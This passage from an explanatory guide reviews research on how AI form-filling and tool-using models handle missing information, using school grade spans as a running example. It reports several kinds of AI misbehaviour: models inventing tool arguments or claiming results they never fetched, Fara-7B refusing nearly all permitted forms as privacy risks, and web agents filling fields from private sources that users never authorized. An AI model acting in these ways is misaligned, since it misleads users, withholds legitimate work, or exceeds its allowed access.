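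The subject matter may affect the rate too. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B often referred to documents it had not retrieved when writing about AI and the environment, but not when writing from legal and business papers about Trump's interests in Scotland. The paper's severity index for hallucinations was 22.5 for the first collection and 1.5 for the second. The paper suggests that the model had learned far more about the first topic in training. The comparison covers only two collections, which also differ in other ways, so it does not establish that the subject matter caused the difference. It is still a reason to test a school form on obscure schools as well as famous ones.

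### Missing arguments in tool calls

When a model operates other software, it fills in something very like a form. In a *tool call*, the model sends a program a request with a value for each argument, such as the date and destination for a flight booking service. If the user has not given a required value, the model can ask for it or make one up.

Testers can create such gaps automatically because the tool's description lists the required arguments. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) chose one required argument for each tool and had a language model rewrite the user's request without it. This produced 1,062 requests to which a model should respond by asking for the missing value. Several families of models, all now old, chose to ask more than half the time but still often called the tool with an invented value. *Phare* (2025) also removes information from requests and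 uses a program to detect arguments that a model has wrongly inferred.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, tested more recent models on 200 conversations from an established benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In each one the user leaves out a required value and supplies it a turn later. They counted the conversations in which the model asked a question at any point:

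| Model | Asked a question | Passed the benchmark's own grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% |

GPT-5.4 requested missing values less than half as often as the older GPT-5, so newer models are not always more careful. A model that doesn't request a value may have looked it up with another tool or skipped the step instead of inventing one. The first column therefore gives only an upper limit on how often a model invented a value. For GPT-5.4, that limit is 56% of conversations, assuming it never both requested and invented a value in the same conversation.

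The second column shows how a test can miss inventions altogether. xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically for tool calls, hardly ever asked, yet it has the best grade in the table. The benchmark compares the system's state with the correct one and skips turns where the model should have done nothing. In one example, a model called a tool with the made-up login token "my_token". The user then supplied the real one, the model repeated the call, and the conversation passed. Similarly, a tester who looks only at the final saved form would not see that the tool had guessed "K-5" and the user had corrected it.

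Checking the format doesn't catch invented values either. "K-5" would pass any such check because it is a valid grade span. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.1% of failed tool calls by seven leading models broke the schema. The rest were correctly formatted but had wrong values.

The software around the model also affects the rate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined cases where a model reported a result without having called the tool. In 462 of 469 such cases from commercial models, the model had written both the call and a final answer in one response, and the test software stopped at the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with that software and in 93.5% of runs through its own tool-calling interface. A builder therefore needs the rate for the finished product, including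 its prompt, schema and any second request like the one OmniFill used to fill blanks.

### A worked example

Suppose the tool from the start of this section enters a grade span on 12 of the 60 pages from which the tester deleted the grades, and leaves the field blank on 3 of the 60 original pages. Its invention rate is 12/60 = 20%, and its omission rate is 3/60 = 5%.

With so few pages, chance alone could have moved these figures a good deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which Usman also used, works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of pages and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

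(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 60, this gives (0.232 ± 0.106) / 1.064, or about 12% to 32%. The interval for omissions is 2% to 14%. If the tool had invented nothing on any of the 60 pages, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The tester would need about 300 pages with no inventions to lower that limit to about 1%.

The formula assumes that the 60 cases are independent. If they are three fields on each of 20 pages, a model that invents one value on a page may be likely to invent the others too. If it always invents all three or none, the tester has only 20 independent results, and the interval widens to between 8% and 42%. Repeated runs on the same page cause the same problem. Mohammadi ran each case five times, so Haiku's 71% (140 unsupported claims about 196 uncovered parts) includes repeated runs of the same cases.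 The formula would give an interval of 65% to 77%. Mohammadi instead resampled whole cases, keeping each case's five runs together, and got 55% to 86%.

Changing the judge can shift a measured rate by more than chance would. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as judge of the same answers, Haiku's own rate rose from 71% to 85%, and its lead over Llama in the share of parts handled correctly disappeared. A form with separate boxes mostly avoids this problem because a few lines of code can check whether a box is empty. A person or model needs to judge only the text boxes, where an entry like "not stated" has to count as a blank.

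Identical settings can produce different results. At temperature 0, one of Mohammadi's cases received the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day, but six days later all three runs gave the opposite answer. A tester comparing two prompts should therefore run both on the same pages on the same day, and repeat the comparison on another day before trusting a small difference.

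## How often the guesses are right

An invention rate does not show how many of the guesses were true. Aveni and colleagues called OmniFill's guesses "largely correct" but gave no figure. Government statistics can at least provide the *base rate*, here the share of schools for which a typical guess such as "K-5" would be true.

### Grade spans in US schools

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US government agency, counts public schools by the grades they teach. NCES's *Public elementary schools, by grade span, average school enrollment, and state* (2019) covers the 2017-18 school year. It includes 47,187 schools that start at prekindergarten, kindergarten or first grade and end at grade 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8:

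| Last grade taught | Schools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 4,985 | 11% |
| 5 | 25,906 | 55% |
| 6 | 9,470 | 20% |
| 8 | 6,826 | 14% |

A tool that always guessed that these schools end at grade 5 would be right 55% of the time. The K-6 school in the OmniFill study was not unusual, since a fifth of these schools end at grade 6.

High schools vary less in the grades they teach. In NCES's *Public secondary schools, by grade span, average school enrollment, and state* (2017), 15,635 (65%) of the 24,040 secondary schools in 2015-16 taught grades 9-12. That total includes 2,594 schools that taught only grades 7-8 or 7-9, which a tool would seldom mistake for high schools. Of the 20,585 schools that ended at grade 12, 76% taught grades 9-12.

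The elementary figure is probably too high for a form that requires the exact grades. The table counts K-5 schools together with those that start at prekindergarten, so "K-5" would be wrong for some of the 25,906. It also puts 6,784 schools under other spans, which would include K-2. If all 6,784 were elementary schools that a tool guessed wrong, the 55% would fall to 48%. The 2017-18 table appears to be the latest with this breakdown, and some schools will have changed their grades since.

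### What knowing the state adds

A school's page usually gives its address, so a model can take the state into account. In Florida, 1,656 of the 2,148 schools in this group (77%) end at grade 5. In Utah, only 124 of 595 (21%) end at grade 5 and 73% end at grade 6, so "K-6" is a much better guess than "K-5" for an elementary school there.

Across the whole country, though, guessing by state raises the share of correct guesses only from 55% to 57%. Grade 5 is the most common last grade in 41 states and in Washington, DC, so the guess changes only in the other nine states. In those nine, guessing the state's most common last grade raises the share from 26% to 48%, but they have only 8% of the schools.

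The state is more useful for judging how far to trust a guess. "K-5" is the best guess in both Florida and California, but in California only 44% of these schools end at grade 5, and 35% end at grade 6. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 70% of the guesses it gives a 70% chance are true. A tool that gave every "K-5" guess a 55% chance would be calibrated nationwide, but that probability would be much too high in Utah and too low in Florida. A builder whose users all work in one state should check calibration in that state.

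Guessing the typical value also concentrates the errors on atypical schools. A tool that always enters "K-5" is wrong about every school with a different grade range, so the errors don't cancel out in a long list. Someone who later searches the list for schools with a sixth grade will find none of the K-6 and K-8 schools, which make up about a third of the 47,187.

### Schools that don't list their grades

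The base rates describe all schools, but the tool guesses only for schools whose pages don't list the grades. Whether those schools are typical depends on why the grades are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. If web editors are equally likely to forget the grades at any school, the base rates apply unchanged. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". If Utah's pages omit the grades more often than Florida's, the national figure no longer applies, but the figure for each state still does. This case is confusingly called "missing at random".

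The hardest case is "missing not at random", where a value's absence depends on the value itself. K-8 schools might advertise their grades because some parents look for them, while K-5 schools might see no reason to mention theirs. A guess of "K-5" would then be right more often than the base rate implies. If instead schools with complicated grade spans tend to leave them out, the guess would be right less often. A tester can't tell which is happening from the pages that list their grades, and has to look up the true grades for a sample of the pages that don't.

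A model may also do better than the base rate because it has memorized details of the particular school or uses a clue, such as a photo caption about sixth-graders. A model that gets 55% of a national sample right has only matched the base rate, since a tool that enters "K-5" every time would do as well.

### Filling gaps in well-known tables

Researchers call filling in missing values in a table *imputation*. They can measure its accuracy by hiding known values and comparing the guesses with them. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested five language models and six standard methods this way in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*. Two of the standard methods, MICE and missForest, don't use the meaning of the columns. MICE predicts the gaps in each column from the other columns and repeats this many times, and missForest does much the same with decision trees.

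The test used 20 public datasets, most of them medical, and nine synthetic ones. The researchers hid 5%, 10% or 20% of the values. The language models received blocks of 40 rows and 10 columns and had to fill every gap. The error is the root mean square difference between the guesses and the true values, divided by the column's range, so 0.2 means a typical guess missed by about a fifth of the range. The table shows results for completely random gaps and for gaps concentrated among high values. The figures for public data are averages over the three percentages of hidden values.

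| Method | Public data, random gaps | Generated data, random gaps | Public data, high values missing | Generated data, high values missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.322 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.225 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.429 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.437 | 0.425 |

On the public data, Gemini and Claude had clearly smaller errors than the standard methods. The other three language models did no better than MICE when the gaps were random. On the generated data, MICE did much better than Gemini and Claude when the gaps were random. When high values were missing, all four methods were about equally bad.

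Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the language models did well on public data because of what they had learned in training. That is likely, but the test cannot show whether the models used general knowledge, such as the tendency of blood pressure to rise with age, or memorized rows of a famous dataset. Memorization is a real possibility because the researchers found their public datasets by asking a Gemini model to list some, expecting it to name ones it had seen in training, and then told the models which dataset they were working on. Only general knowledge would help with a company's private records.

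The generated data may also overstate the accuracy of MICE, because some of those tables appear to contain duplicated columns, from which a regression can recover a missing value exactly. Familiarity with a dataset is not enough for a language model to outperform standard methods. On the well-known Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, no language model beat the best standard method in any of the nine combinations of amount and kind of missing data. Mangussi and colleagues suggest this was because the dataset has 31 columns and the models saw only ten at a time.

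The paper reports no hallucinations for Gemini and Claude, but it counts as hallucinations only answers that the software could not use, such as a table with the wrong number of columns. A plausible but wrong number did not count. The prompt forbade placeholders such as "?", so the models had to supply a number for every gap.

In *Data Language Models*, Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that patterns within a table are more useful for restoring missing values than knowledge of the world. Their company, SchemaLabs, trained a small model on more than 2.3 million tables, and they report that it restored missing values with a lower average error than leading language models. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but the result fits the generated data in the table above.

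The best basis for a form-filling tool's guesses depends on how many records it has. When a user enters their first school, MICE has no table to work from, so the model's knowledge from training is the only basis for a guess. After several hundred schools, the saved records could show which grade spans are common in the user's districts, and might be a better basis than the model's knowledge of schools in general.

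### Filling gaps in surveys

A tool can guess individual values well and still distort a dataset. Entering "K-5" for every California school gives more correct entries than any other fixed guess, but it makes it look as if no elementary school in the state taught sixth grade. Survey researchers face the same problem when people skip questions, because they want an accurate picture of the population.

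In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues filled in more than 5 million answers from US and German surveys. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it, hid half the answers, and used an imputation method to fill them in. They then calculated how strongly the answers were linked to political ideology and compared this with the link in the full data.

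The error in the table below is the difference between the two links, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. *Coverage* is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true link, and it should be 95%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best of the language models. In its better version, the prompt included 100 similar people who had answered the question, and the model gave a probability for each possible answer instead of a single guess.

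| Method | Random gaps: error, coverage | Gaps depend on another recorded answer: error, coverage | Gaps depend on the hidden answer: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with a missing answer | 0.040, 96% | 0.046, 91% | 0.062, 89% |
| MICE | 0.038, 96% | 0.047, 95% | 0.052, 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples | 0.035, 91% | 0.044, 88% | 0.048, 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 0.045, 76% | 0.064, 65% | 0.049, 78% |

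When given examples, the language model had errors within 0.004 of those of MICE, a difference too small to matter. Its intervals were narrower but missed the true value more often, most clearly when whether an answer was missing depended on another recorded answer. It took about 15 minutes on specialized hardware, while the standard methods took 1 to 7 seconds for the same job.

The last row is closest to a tool that guesses from training alone. In two of the three settings, using its filled-in answers to study the link led to larger errors than leaving out the people with missing answers.

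The language model's reliability also varied by topic. Across 14 US survey waves, its coverage with examples fell as low as 76% and was weakest on race and gender, while MICE's coverage never fell below 86%. On two German election surveys, the language model reached 78% and MICE at least 96%. The researchers repeated the procedure many times for two questions with another model, Qwen3-30B, and traced the low coverage there to guesses that leaned in one direction, much as a tool might lean towards "K-5" in every state.

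Accuracy on individual answers would have been a poor way to choose among the methods. A variant of MICE that uses decision trees had the best accuracy score in two of the three settings, but its intervals contained the true value only 73 to 85% of the time. A method can raise its accuracy score by always giving the most likely answer, but this makes people look more alike than they are.

Holtdirk and colleagues tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters, so a leading commercial model might do better. They also chose questions for which missing answers were especially likely to distort the result. Still, a user who wants to count the schools with a sixth grade needs to be able to leave out the guesses, and can't if the tool saves them like any other value.

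### Does the model become less certain when information is missing?

A wrong guess does less harm if users can tell that the model is uncertain. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) tested whether a model's answers vary more when it is given less of the relevant text. The test used 400 questions, each with a paragraph containing the answer. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times with the whole paragraph, ten times with only the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and ten times with none.

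The simplest measure of certainty is *agreement*, the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer. Van Buuren compares it with *entropy*, which also reflects how the other answers are spread. If *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave answer *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Suppose a model answers "K-5" in six of ten runs and "K-6" in the other four. Agreement is 0.6, and entropy is about 0.67. If the other four runs each gave a different answer, agreement would still be 0.6, but entropy would rise to about 1.23. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero.

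Entropy predicted accuracy somewhat better than agreement did. With half of each paragraph removed, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for agreement. On 148 questions where the paragraph made a large difference, removing it cut accuracy to 5%, while agreement was still 52%. Van Buuren describes this as confidence remaining high, although agreement had fallen from nearly 100%. A user who read 52% as the chance of a correct answer would have been badly misled.

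Neither measure detects an error that the model repeats every time. One question asked what AFC stands for, and its paragraph was about the Super Bowl, so the right answer was American Football Conference. Without the paragraph, the model kept answering Asian Football Confederation. That is a reasonable guess from the letters alone, just as "K-5" is a reasonable guess for an elementary school.

On 95 of the questions that the model got right with the paragraph, it also stuck to one answer without it. That answer was right on only 54 of them (57%) and wrong on the other 41.

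A builder could ask for the grades ten times and show the user how often the answers agreed. In Utah, ten answers of "K-5" would look certain but usually be wrong. The check has to use a temperature well above 0, or the answers will hardly vary. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a newer one may vary its answers more sensibly. The calculation needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone can repeat it on the model they use.

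### Recalling facts without documents

Leading models have become much better at abstaining when a guess would probably be wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, covers facts in fields such as law, health and business and supplies no documents. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, a guess therefore raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

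In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on 22%. Gemini's accuracy can be calculated from its net score and its "hallucination rate" of 11%, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including abstentions. The figures in the table are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

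| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, as a share of correct and wrong answers | Net score | Score if an error cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% | 46 | 2 |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini was right far more often when it gave an answer. The last column scores the same answers with a stricter penalty, which would take away nearly all of Claude's points, although Claude might abstain more often if it were told the penalty. Gemini's results look much better for filling in a form where a wrong entry would cause serious problems, while Claude's might be more useful for a rough draft that someone will check anyway.

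The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. In September 2026, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B. This tiny model can't store many facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Claude rarely abstained, so its rate on the newer questions works out to about 69%, even though three-quarters of its full answers were correct.

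When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The best score has since risen to 54, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that most models could already answer. This change lowered most scores. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top three models overall in mid-November, all newer than the models in the table.

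None of this measures how often a guessed grade span is right. The test's questions are difficult, and most have no typical answer to guess, whereas a model can be right about a K-5 school it has never heard of by guessing a typical grade span. The test also lets the model decline to answer, which some forms don't allow.

### Guessing what the user wants

Models also fill gaps in their instructions. A developer who asks for a product description may want it to be easy to skim, or to mention customer support, without saying so. As with guesses about facts, guesses about what someone wants are easier in typical cases.

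In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated only ten of a task's requirements, then checked whether the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met the requirements. Each case is one unstated requirement with one model and one prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. This is a share of cases, not of outputs, and it excludes cases in which the model met the requirement nine times out of ten.

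The models correctly guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, but 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Developers want such formatting in most texts, so a model can learn to include it by default. Situational requirements vary from case to case, and users can easily miss their absence because a travel plan without a weather warning still looks normal.

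Stating every requirement has limited benefit because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out requirements that the model already met by default. A program that searched for the best set of requirements to state raised Llama's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

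A default can change without notice. When the researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Given the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim.

These models are now old, and the study did not test guesses about facts. But a form-filling tool that fills in a school's grades correctly without instructions about them also relies on a default. An update to the model could make the tool guess "K-5" more often in Utah, or abstain less often, even if the prompt and the form stay the same. A builder who has measured how often the guesses are right should repeat the test with each new version of the model, and include enough atypical schools to detect a change.

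## Choosing between a guess, a question and a blank

A builder who knows how often a tool's guesses are right still has to decide whether the tool should make them. When a school's page doesn't list which grades it teaches, the tool can enter "K-5", ask the user, or leave the box empty. A guess saves the user searching and typing, and is often right. A question can get the true value, but it interrupts the user, who may not know the answer either. A blank leaves the user to look up the value, but makes it obvious that something is missing.

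### When a guess beats a blank

Suppose that the user would fill in a blank correctly, given time. Let *p* be the chance that the tool's guess is right and *s* the time that a right guess saves. If the guess is wrong, the user catches the error with probability *d* and spends an extra time *f* fixing it. Otherwise the error stays in the form and later costs *L*. On average, a prefilled guess beats a blank when

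*p*·*s* > (1 − *p*)·[*d*·*f* + (1 − *d*)·*L*].

The left side is the expected time saved, and the right side is the expected time lost. The table assumes that a right guess saves 20 seconds, fixing a caught error takes 10 seconds, and an uncaught error wastes ten minutes (600 seconds) of someone's time, perhaps on a call to the wrong school.

| Chance the guess is right | Chance the user catches an error | Expected saving (seconds) | Expected loss (seconds) | Better choice |
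|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 19 | 27 | blank |
| 95% | 90% | 19 | 3.5 | guess |
| 55% | 10% | 11 | 243 | blank |
| 55% | 90% | 11 | 31 | blank |

The first two rows differ only in how often the user catches an error, but that changes the guess from wasting 8 seconds on average to saving more than 15. Telling users that a value is a guess could make it worth offering, if the label gets them to check. How much labels raise *d* has to be measured. They are unlikely to make the 55% guess worth offering, because with these times, users would have to catch nearly 98% of the errors. That guess is about as good as always guessing that a US elementary school ends at grade 5.

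The rule also gives a confidence threshold for guessing, *p* > *C*/(*s* + *C*), where *C* is the average time lost to a wrong guess (the expression in square brackets). Kalai and colleagues give the same threshold, with *C*/*s* as the penalty for an error. The threshold is 96% when users catch a tenth of the errors and 78% when they catch nine-tenths. Even in Florida, where 77% of the elementary schools counted earlier end at grade 5, guessing the typical value falls just short of the lower threshold. But if users lost only 20 seconds to an uncaught error, as they might in a rough list that someone will check anyway, the threshold would be 49% even for inattentive users, and the 55% guess would be worth making.

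The formula leaves out the time users spend checking correct guesses. In the second row, a blank becomes the better choice if checking takes more than about 15 seconds per guess. If users have to search the school's website to check a guess, that may take as long as finding the grades without a guess, in which case the guess saves almost no time.

It also adds together time saved and time lost, even though different people may be affected. The person filling in the form saves 20 seconds, while a colleague loses ten minutes to the error months later. Users may therefore like a tool that makes their organization worse off. On the other hand, some users never fill in the blanks, like the OmniFill participant who moved on without the principal's name. Then *s* should include the value of having the fact at all, which makes guessing more attractive.

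### When a question is worth the interruption

Now suppose an agent fills in a form and submits it without anyone reviewing the entries. A guess that is 55% likely to be right then loses 0.45 × 600 = 270 seconds on average. If a question takes 30 seconds of the user's time and 2% of answers are wrong, asking loses 30 + 0.02 × 600 = 42 seconds on average, which is far better. A guess that is 95% likely to be right loses 30 seconds on average, so the agent should guess. Guessing and asking have the same average loss when the guess has a 7% chance of being wrong.

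*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalized agents, proves a rule of this kind for a choice between accepting and rejecting. The agent should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for asking, as a fraction of the penalty for an error, plus the error rate of the user's answers. Here the fraction is 30/600 = 0.05, and adding an error rate of 0.02 gives the same 7%. The proof assumes that the user's answers are equally reliable whichever option is correct, and it doesn't show how reliable real users are.

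A more general method, described in *Value of Information* (2026), chooses among several possible questions. For each question, the agent estimates how good its decision would be after each possible answer, averages these estimates, and subtracts the value of acting now and a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or none if no result is positive. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to ask only if the answer could change the decision. If a form offers only "elementary", "middle" and "high", for example, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the school teaches K-5 or K-6. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant of this kind on ambiguous questions and household tasks. It asked fewer questions and did better than several alternatives, including one that chose questions by how much they would reduce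 its uncertainty.

Questions work best when only the user knows the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test built around such facts, which are in neither the request nor the records. The agent has to find the few that would change its decision, and a program calculates exactly how much each one matters. A passenger's travel dates are facts of this kind, but a school's grades usually aren't. Most participants in the OmniFill study had never heard of the schools they picked, or at least had to look up their details, so a question about grades would mostly have interrupted them and left the field blank.

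For a school, the tool may do better to look further, since the "K-6" in that study was on another page of the same website. Such a search needs limits, because *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that web agents often fill a missing field from private sources that the user never authorized.

How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it is asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. A form-filling tool can reduce the disruption by collecting its questions and asking them together at the end of a page.

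Some users need questions more than others. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-using agents with different kinds of users. Requirements the user never mentioned accounted for 22.9% of the losses for seniors, but only 6.2% for experts. A builder who tests a tool only on colleagues may conclude that it rarely needs to ask. Questions would not fix most of the failures, because in 59.9% of the cases where the agent lost points, it had engaged with the requirements the user raised and still missed at least one.

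### Training an agent to ask

Developers can also train a model to stop or ask when it lacks information. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser from screenshots. Microsoft trained it to stop at *critical points*, such as entering personal data or making a purchase. It stopped in time in 19 of 23 test tasks. Stopping prevents mistakes but leaves the user with an unfinished form.

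Its successor, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), sorts requests by whether the user has permitted submission, given all the details of the task, and given all the personal information the task requires. For nearly every combination with something missing, the model is meant to fill in what the user has provided, ask for the rest page by page and then carry on, submitting only with permission.

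To produce training examples, the researchers had GPT-5.4 fill in 133 real forms made with the form builder Tally. A second GPT-5.4 played the user and supplied missing details or permission when asked. Automated checks removed runs that broke the rules, leaving 8,505 runs, 71% of which included at least one question. These checks were important because the tool-call test by Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-5.4 doesn't reliably ask questions on its own.

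In one of these examples, a user asks an agent to submit a review of a colleague, Olga Petrova. The request gives the ratings and permission to submit, but the form also requires an answer to "What can Olga Petrova do better to improve?" The agent asks the user what comment to enter, although a language model could easily write a plausible one. It then copies the reply word for word and submits the form without asking for permission again.

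The published results show a large improvement in filling in forms, but give little evidence of how often the trained model asks for a missing value instead of inventing it. On test forms where the user had provided all the information and permitted submission, Fara-7B scored 0% because it refused nearly every form as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new examples scored about 80%, but it had nothing to ask about on these forms. The web benchmarks had no user, and every question received the same automatic reply telling the model to continue without making anything up.

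In an analysis of errors on one benchmark, WebTailBench, the smallest Fara-1.5 model invented an action or details about the user in 6.6% of its runs with an error, and the largest did so in 2.3%. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 0.2%, even though the researchers had removed its option to ask. GPT-5.4 more often left the task incomplete, doing so in 91.5% of its runs with an error, compared with 74.0% for the largest Fara-1.5 model.

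Awadallah and colleagues also had to correct the benchmark. Its original scoring penalized agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even if they could only continue by inventing the details. The new version counts stopping there as a success. The old scoring is an example of the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Early guesses are hard to undo

A tool could also guess first and ask later, but the early guess may interfere with the answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

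Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in parts over a conversation than when they received it all at once. They often answered before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers. On code and math problems, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores, since the models may answer early on some kinds of problems and wait on others.

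Repeating the user's facts helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it had all the facts from the start, 59.1 when it received them gradually, and 76.6 when it received them gradually and the user restated them all at the end. The model had the same facts in all three cases, so the earlier conversation apparently still lowered its score after the facts were restated.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a loss of this kind in all five models they tested, most of them newer than GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored lower when they received everything gradually than when they received it all at once. The difference ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, and was 0.193 for GPT-4o. To test whether the models' own replies caused the loss, the researchers replaced all the earlier ones with "Acknowledged" and generated the final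 answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027. The score for tool calls, the task most like filling in a form, rose by 0.223, but the score for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

They also replaced one reply at a time in selected conversations that had gone badly. Where answers were either right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of 157 conversations. This figure probably overstates the effect, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and a new attempt sometimes succeeds by chance. In a smaller check on Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation with that reply unchanged. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that, on math problems, removing a model's earlier replies recovered part of the loss.

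A wrong guess can become harder to correct when the user doesn't object to it. According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), models often treat a user's next message as confirming an earlier assumption that the user just hadn't corrected. Something similar can happen when a user saves a form without noticing the guessed "K-5". If the tool sends saved forms to the model as examples, as OmniFill did, the guess becomes part of the context for the next school. To prevent this, a builder can leave unconfirmed guesses out of the examples and build each new prompt from the collected text alone.

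A model can also abandon an abstention too easily. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when models abandoned an initial abstention, they accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. So if a tool leaves the grades blank and the user asks whether they might be K-5, a "yes" is poor evidence that they are.

Training can reduce these problems. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to gradually revealed instructions as they would to complete ones. The models reached 92 to 100% of their usual performance. Builders usually can't retrain a commercial model this way, so the simplest precaution is to have it ask before guessing.

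### Building the choice into the form

A school database may require a grade span before anyone can save a record. Builders often copy that requirement into the model's schema, so the model has no valid way to leave the field blank. The schema can instead allow null while the form still requires the user to enter a value before saving. If nobody needs the grade span, the field should be optional for the user too.

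Every fixed-choice list needs an escape value, such as "not stated". It should be separate from "none" and from "no change", or the tool will repeat the ambiguity of OmniFill's "false". Usman suggests an automated check that flags every required fixed-choice field without an escape value, and recommends that the people who review prompts also review schemas. Some models ignore escape values, so the builder still has to test whether the chosen model uses them.

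The tool also needs a policy for missing values before it starts filling in the form. *CRAFT* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a spreadsheet system that first makes a plan, including how to handle fields without evidence. The paper's test counts a form as fully correct only if the fields that should be blank are blank. On forms that drew on several files, the system filled in 67% of the fields correctly but got only 43% of the forms entirely right.

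A separate entry for the *basis* of each value lets the tool treat copied values and guesses differently. For a page without grades, the model could return:

```
"grades": {
  "value": null,
  "basis": "not_stated",
  "passage": null,
  "guess": "K-5"
}
```

If the page gave the grades, "value" would hold them, "basis" would be "copied" and "passage" would contain the sentence that gives them. Because the guess has its own entry, the program can show or hide it, and nobody can accidentally save it to the database as a fact from the page. The model can also get the basis wrong, so the program should check that the passage appears on the page and contains the value.

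The program, not the model, should apply the confidence threshold. The program can then use a different threshold for each field, which is useful because a wrong emergency contact does more harm than a wrong grade span. The value of *p* should come from a test on pages that lack the fact, broken down by state or kind of school where that makes a difference. The model's consistency is a poor substitute for this test, since Van Buuren's experiment showed that a model can keep giving the same wrong answer.

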